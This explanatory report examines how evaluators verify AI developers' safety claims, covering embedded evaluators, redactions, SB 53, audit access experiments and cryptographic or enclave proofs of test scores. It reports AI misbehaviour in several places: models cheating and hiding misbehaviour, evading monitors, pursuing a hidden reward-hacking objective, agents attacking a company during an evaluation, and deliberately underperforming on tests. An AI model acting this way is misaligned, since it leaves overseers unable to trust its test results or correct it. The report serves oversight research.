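METR spent 12 August to 29 October on a wider assessment of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR held about fifteen interviews and saw data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, and neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

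To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving, METR probably found records more useful than access to the models would have been. Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most employees, including models it never released. METR could then place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones.

Most of the METR team concluded that, by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The case that the August wording was misleading comes from Anthropic's own private text. The October estimate by itself doesn't prove the wording misleading, since it covers a later period and measures progress in a particular way.

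The benchmark analysis also shows how much an evaluator's choice of method can change the result, even with good records. METR's main calculation gave an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who picked a method after seeing the results could have reported almost no acceleration or nearly a threefold one. METR published the range, which is a good partial substitute for preregistration.

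Interviews and polls were less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may set up experiments 12 times as fast and still wait for the same training run. Staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

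METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it wasn't allowed to discuss, but readers can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusions.

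Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a reasonable defence of some secrecy, and Anthropic voluntarily gave METR the document that made the criticism possible. But Anthropic also decided which details were too sensitive to publish, including some that might have strengthened the criticism.

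In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. The article also quotes Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the assessment. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which goes further than the review's cautious wording about July.

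A narrower review from October shows how much METR's finding depended on access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions while the company reviewed their work. Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether the company left evidence out. Embedded evaluators now work under broader terms.

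### Employees who report problems

An employee who saw the selective team drop nine runs could report it without waiting for the company to invite an investigator. But employees may see only part of what happened, and might not know, for example, that a bug had ruined those runs. They may also have a grievance, and those with accurate information may keep quiet to protect their careers.

Contracts can discourage insiders from speaking publicly. In 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and released former employees from them.

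Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has punished someone for raising concerns. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a safety planning document shared with three outside researchers for comment. According to Aschenbrenner, the company said a memo to board members about poor security was why it fired Aschenbrenner instead of giving a warning. OpenAI told Business Insider that raising concerns with the board did not lead to the firing. The two accounts conflict over the company's reasons, and as with other claims about internal process, only internal records or testimony could settle the matter.

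### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some process claims legal force. It applies to developers of the most computationally expensive models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and follow it
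- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so it would still exist if an investigator demanded it in that time.

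If the selective team's company published 44% as its test result while knowing about the other nine runs, it might well break the ban. The state would still have to find out about those runs and show that omitting them was material. A statement such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would be much harder to challenge if the company's private central estimate was just below two.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the publicity and the forced disclosure of documents in a lawsuit may deter developers more than the fine.

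SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, and it may not protect a software engineer who happens to see unreported evaluation runs, though more general whistleblower laws may help.

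Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents attacked a real company, but they did so during an evaluation and injured nobody.

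### Reporting standards for evaluations

SB 53 lets companies decide how much detail to give about each test. Researchers have proposed more detailed reporting standards, including "audit cards", which Goyal and colleagues cite. These would standardise evaluation reports and include the auditor's identity, level and type of access, and possible conflicts of interest, as well as the safeguards that protected the integrity of the process. METR's account of its six days at OpenAI already contains much of this information.

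STREAM, a standard proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological evaluations, focuses on the tests themselves. It lists what developers should report: which version of the model they tested, how they elicited its abilities, how they graded the answers and how the results supported their conclusion about risk. These items closely match the process claims in the table at the start of this section. OpenAI's recommendations for outside evaluations cover several of the same points.

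A company can answer every question on such a form and still lie, so a completed form doesn't verify a process claim. But a question such as "How many times did you run this test?" would stop the selective team from publishing 44% and staying silent about the other nine runs. The team would have to disclose all ten runs or write down a false number, and the lie could later come out through a log, a colleague or the attorney general.

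## What evaluators gain from access inside the company

An evaluator inside the company could check the logs and find all ten of the selective team's runs, while outsiders would learn of them only through a leak or a lawsuit. But well before AI companies began letting evaluators in, researchers disagreed about whether auditors need to see inside a system or can judge it by its results.

### The dispute over black-box audits

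Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs can't carry out a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits of algorithms, answered five of their objections in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe.

| Objection to black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can't anticipate strange inputs, so they rely on rules of thumb about what to try | Auditors can use all the historical data on how the system treated real people |
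| Auditors can't study the system's components separately | An audit should find out whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes it can look for the cause |
| A system can pass the tests and still reason badly | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Methods for explaining a model's decisions from outside are unreliable | Such explanations are almost always nonsense, so auditors should measure harm |
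| The results give little help with fixing failures | An auditor paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's position is strong for a system that decides, for example, which patients get extra care, because such a system makes many similar decisions and each one leaves a record. An auditor with those records can see whether Black patients fared worse than others without access to the weights.

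However, O'Neil gets those records from the companies that run the systems, sometimes because a regulator insists. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is black-box access to the model combined with a good deal of outside-the-box access. A customer of Claude or GPT has no comparable record of how the model responded to other users.

Historical data also can't show a harm that hasn't happened yet, such as help with a novel weapon. And a record of passing tests is less reassuring if the model can recognise tests and behave differently in real use. O'Neil's method therefore works best for frequent, measurable harms, but many claims in a frontier model's system card concern rare or hidden ones.

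### An audit with a known answer

In 2025, researchers led by a team at Anthropic tested the value of deeper access with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that access matters.

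The game is suggestive, but it was very small. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be the API team. The winning teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two an auditor needs more. And because the researchers had planted the objective, the game doesn't show how often auditors would find one that arose by accident.

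### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They treated access to the model, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as three resources that might substitute for one another. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the audit and measured how well it did.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
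|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to this query or to a different one? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, logit, hidden layers | Prediction, logit, hidden layers | Reply text, summary of log probabilities, hidden layers |
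| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | At least 100 and at most 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage in a network's calculation. The researchers added these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

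The fairness results support O'Neil. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and when the probe was fairly large, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs can estimate it without seeing the internals.

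Manipulation gave the opposite result. For each query, the simulated developer found a similar input that the classifier had put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, and reported the answer to that input instead. An auditor who saw only predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the AUROC to about 0.69. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains input information that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries hardly helped.

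The simulated developer falsified its answers but handed over the real internal numbers the model had computed for the substituted input, which gave the probe a mismatch to find. A developer could try to invent those numbers too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, because the numbers would have to be consistent across many layers, but they say an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the invented numbers.

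In the third task, a system prompt instructed the language model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Giving auditors 30 times as many transcripts would therefore not quite make up for withholding a single layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so in this task an auditor could get most of the benefit with far less than full access.

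The models in these averages differed widely. From the reply text alone, AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new kinds, a model denies knowing the answer when a user states a harmful purpose. An auditor testing for dangerous knowledge would want to detect this concealment. In another, a model responds to such a purpose by picking a different answer, and probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing on these lies.

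More data usually made the probes slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies, probably because they had learned details specific to the kind they were trained on. Hidden layers sometimes had the same effect. The probes did best on the changed answers when given only the reply and its log probabilities, which the leading APIs have largely stopped returning.

The experiment covers only three tasks, two of them on tiny classifiers, and another auditing method might do better with the same resources. The researchers could also train their lie detectors on replies labelled as lies or as honest, but an auditor of a new frontier model would have few labelled examples of the lies that matter most, even with access to the model's internals.

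### What tests of a finished model miss

Goyal and colleagues' experiments concern access to a finished model, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by trying to tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

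An outside test can also be hard to interpret when a model's behaviour looks better. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the model's open cheating and concealment of misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour and so would probably notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot check for this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

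### The arrangements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in September that the field had no standards for access or reporting and no settled way to fund the evaluations.

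In October, Anthropic began giving METR what the company calls employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

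Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of "employee level" access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors, but their access is narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

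Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the larger projects, in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI. The table compares it with the other arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
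| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, raw chains of thought and selected internal tests |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |

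These evaluators can examine claims that no API customer could. METR can compare what happened in a training run with what the monitors flagged, for example, and Transluce can read OpenAI's alignment tests, not just their scores. But OpenAI and each evaluator agree on the subject in advance. An evaluator who finds a lead outside that subject may have to ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

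### Who can redact what

Companies had more control over what METR published under its earlier agreements. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, OpenAI reviewed METR's report and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

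The newer agreements protect evaluators' conclusions better than the evidence behind them. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It said, however, that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed.

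Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to its pilot. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

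The attestation rule helps readers because OpenAI couldn't later dismiss a statement it had attested to as one engineer's mistake. But the rule is least helpful when an employee contradicts the company. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that the team ran an evaluation ten times, and OpenAI won't confirm it. Apollo would need to find the logs before it could publish the claim.

Transluce faces a stricter limit, since it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model. Under these terms, an evaluator who had found this behaviour before the attack could have told OpenAI but not the public. Transluce will send its full findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions.

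### The evaluators' conditions and the EU code

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks companies to accept at least these conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disagree publicly.
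3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding doesn't depend on what they find.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

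OpenAI's choice of four organisations partly meets the second condition. Its pilot clearly doesn't meet the fifth, and the ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models goes well beyond the redactions that the third allows. Anthropic comes closer on access, but its right to redact any non-public information in METR's acceleration assessment was also broader than the letter would allow.

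Independence is harder to judge. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The letter says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets this condition depends partly on how much of its other work involves Claude. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

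The EU's Code of Practice calls only for "appropriate" access, which is much less specific than the letter. Transluce's six weeks would exceed the 20 business days in the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels, and Goodfire's work on model internals belongs in the highest. But the levels are cumulative, which doesn't fit embedded evaluation well, because an evaluator may see detailed records of one training run and still lack access to a version of the model without refusal training.

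The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than outside evaluators have. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses an evaluator's request can still face a similar one from the Commission.

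### The security of evaluator access

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, because every extra person or computer with access to a model creates another way to steal or misuse it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts these risks into seven categories. An attacker could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, manipulate it, bypass its safeguards or steal an evaluator's credentials. Someone could also expose information by accident, or keep their access after the evaluation ends. The report, from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, draws on 39 experts. Google supported the project.

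Attackers already target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation that works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is an especially attractive target, because a single breach could expose the secrets of two rivals.

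Hurel and colleagues base their remedies on established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. This is sensible for an evaluator running a known test, but harder to apply to an investigator looking for unknown problems, who can't say in advance which records will matter. The AI Evaluator Forum's demand that evaluators get the same access as a highly privileged employee avoids that difficulty but increases the damage a stolen account could do.

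When evaluators work on company premises and devices, they are less likely to lose confidential data, but they depend more on the company's systems for accurate and complete records. Comparing records with one another, as METR did in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

### Trusting the evaluator

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states in its title an objection that applies to all these arrangements, and raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. For example, Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors were unreliable on new kinds of lies even with full access to a model's internals. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

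Evaluators can also have the right records and still be unsure how to interpret them. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about how to combine it. Readers of the public report can't try another interpretation because they don't have that evidence.

A favourable report therefore depends on several steps that readers can't observe. Suppose the company's safety claim is false. Let *s* be the probability that the evaluator sees the damaging evidence, *u* the probability that they then recognise what it means, and *r* the probability that they can and do report it. By Bayes' rule, a report that finds no problem multiplies the odds that the claim is true by at most

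1/(1 − *s* × *u* × *r*)

The limit is about 2 if all three probabilities are 0.8, and about 7 if they are all 0.95. Employee-like access mainly raises *s*, while expertise raises *u*. The right to disclose that a redaction affected the conclusions raises *r*, because the evaluator can at least warn readers that something important is missing.

A second evaluator can help a good deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each has probabilities of 0.8, two favourable reports raise the limit from about 2 to about 4. But if the company withholds the same file from both, the second report adds much less. This is a reason to let evaluators choose which records to examine and to let them publish their disagreements.

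Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can see evidence too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish and share reasoned conclusions about it. Readers then have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. That may be a good trade, since METR has less reason than Anthropic to make Anthropic look safe, and its reputation depends on being right. But METR also needs companies to keep giving it access, and it has admitted that this affects how it writes.

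Even lawmakers may not get to see the evidence. In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

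## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of what was run

The British committee couldn't check the redacted evidence without seeing it. When the evidence is the result of a calculation, a developer can sometimes use cryptography or secure hardware to prove a fact about a closed model while keeping the model secret.

Take the selective team's score of 44 out of 100 on a weapons test. Suppose the developer won't show anyone the model's weights, and the outside auditor who wrote the questions won't publish them. The developer and the auditor want to prove to the public that this model scored 44 on these questions.

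### Committing to the model and the questions

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. Before the test, the developer publishes

*c_W* = Hash(*W* ‖ *r*)

where *W* is the weights, *r* is a secret random number and ‖ means that the two are joined. The auditor publishes *c_Q* = Hash(*Q* ‖ *s*) for the questions *Q*, with another random number *s*. These strings are commitments. Neither side can swap its file later, because the new file wouldn't match the published string. The random numbers stop outsiders from testing guesses. Without *r*, for example, anyone could check whether the developer's model was a copy of a particular open model by hashing that model.

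A commitment lets an embedded evaluator or a court confirm later that a file is the one the developer named before the test, though it doesn't prove a score. It also provides a fixed reference, which a statistical fingerprint lacks when the developer's own endpoint is the only source of the model.

### A zero-knowledge proof of the score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that it has a *W* and *Q* that match the two commitments, and that a published test program gives 44 when it runs *W* on *Q*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing either file. Roughly, it works as follows:

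1. The developer rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, because rounding differences between computers would otherwise leave no single right answer to prove.
2. The developer runs the test, records the intermediate values and commits to that record.
3. Each multiplication, rounding and grading step becomes an equation that the recorded values must satisfy.
4. Random numbers, called challenges, combine the equations into a few. If any equation is false, the combination almost certainly fails.
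5. The developer reveals a few values for checking and masks them with random numbers, so that they disclose nothing about the weights.

The combination almost certainly fails because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If a challenge comes from a set of *N* numbers, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws such challenges from about 2¹²⁴ numbers and bounds the proof's error at about one in 10³¹.

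The proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer still sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them. The auditor can protect the current test by withholding the questions until the developer has committed to the weights, but the developer could then train its next model on those questions.

Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. According to *DiFR* (2025), a 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, so proving 2,000 tokens one pass at a time would have taken 18 days. Sable instead proves a finished text all at once. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. If each of the 100 questions took 4,096 tokens, proving the score of 44 would take about 2.6 hours and cost $6.40. A developer could easily afford to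 prove one test this way, though not every customer's request.

However, Sable omits the masking in step 5. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends the current version only for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights. The company's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a text of 1,024 tokens. That could be enough when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but not when it has to reason first. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser rule.

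Both systems prove the score of the model's whole-number version, and the original model's score may be different. On two Qwen3 models, Solberg's conversion changed scores on two standard benchmarks by up to 1.7 percentage points. In the example, extra safeguards apply at a score of 45 or higher, so a difference that small could determine whether the developer needs them.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by spot-checking the floating-point calculation that the provider ran and allowing for rounding errors. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work.

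### A score signed by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to hide the weights and the questions from everyone, including the developer and the auditor:

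1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a record of the image and the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the test code.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, runs the test and releases only the total score.
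4. The chip signs a record that ties the score of 44 to the hashes of the model, code and questions. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which refuses to load weights whose hash doesn't match the record.

The prototype ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper's headline figure for the audit's cost is 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but its table gives that ratio for a CPU without the enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. Generating 4,096 tokens for each of the 100 questions would take about two and a half days and cost $24.

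The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right, while the uncompressed model on the GPU, which also had room for longer inputs, got 58.9%. An attested score of 44 could therefore understate what the full model can do, which in a weapons test could make a dangerous model look safe.

Enclaves that include a GPU should add much less overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect as little as five times, and *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of about 20% on Nvidia's H100. But Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that this hardware couldn't join several GPUs into one enclave, which a frontier model would need.

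Enclaves need less computation than zero-knowledge proofs because readers have to trust the chip's maker instead of relying only on mathematics. Song points out that this means trusting the maker's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's documentation excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection. That is a serious gap if the developer under suspicion keeps the chip in its own building. The parties could repeat the test on chips from several makers, so that faking a score would require breaking all of them, but then a single broken chip could leak the weights and the questions.

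### Checking the model that customers get

A proven score of 44 helps customers only if the developer keeps serving the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that proofs of inference would show whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version.

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation needed by checking only a few requests. The provider commits to a reference model and, for every request, to a small record of the scores behind each token it chose. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, reveals its identity after the answer arrives and requires the provider to prove how far its recorded scores were from the reference model's. Many large differences suggest a cheaper model, because rounding causes small ones.

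If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes 1% of the cheated ones, each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the provider. About 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. In the experiments, checks exposed at least 42% of answers from a much smaller substitute model. At that rate, about 70 checks would be enough. But if the provider cheated on only one request in a million, even the 42% rate would require about 7 million checks.

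Keeping the records reduced throughput by 1% or less. Guo and colleagues present IMMACULATE as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the checks in an enclave, where each check took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer. They also assume that the provider cheats to save money. A developer trying to hide a dangerous model might accept higher costs, or cheat too rarely to be detected.

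*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes spot checks that need even less computation. Committing to a model's intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. But the provider has to reveal some activations, and in one version some weights too.

A check against a single commitment would also raise false alarms about a product like Fable, which openly passes some requests to older models. The developer would also have to commit to the older models and the routing rules. Song's scheme allows separate commitments for additional models.

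### Demonstrations so far

The largest demonstration used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What readers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits | 71 to 93 times as long as an optimised system takes to read the same text | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
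| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
| Schnabl and colleagues' enclave | 8 billion, compressed to 4 bits | About 48 times the price of a GPU | Amazon, which supplies the enclave |
| Guo and colleagues' spot checks | 70 billion | At most 1% of serving capacity, plus the checks | Intel, whose enclave ran the prototype's checks |

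*zkLLMPoT* (2026) suggests that proving time grows more slowly than model size. Increasing the size of a model 104 times, to 13 billion parameters, increased the proving time for 512 tokens 8.3 times, to 130.6 seconds.

All of these are research prototypes tested on models whose weights are public. No developer appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof or an attested score for a current closed model such as Claude or GPT. Even FlashProve, which comes from a developer of closed models, has been demonstrated only on another company's open-weight model.

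### Valid proofs of misleading scores

Each of these methods ties a calculation to a model, but the selective team could still use a valid proof to mislead. It could have a valid proof for each of its ten runs and still pick the one with the lowest score.

An auditor can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the developer has committed to the weights. The seed determines every random choice during the test, so ten runs of the same model with the same test program would give the same score, and the chance of a score below 45 would fall from 77% to 14%. The team could still try ten slightly different checkpoints and publish only the best-looking result. If the auditor issues seeds only for commitments in a public log, readers would see ten entries but only one score. They still wouldn't see practice runs the team did on its own similar questions before committing.

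A proof also can't show that the developer tried hard to get the model's best performance. A test program that allows one attempt, few tokens and no tools produces as valid a proof as a thorough one. If the developer publishes the program, readers can judge the test setup, but they can't tell whether a better prompt or fine-tuning would have raised the score. The proof would also be valid if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

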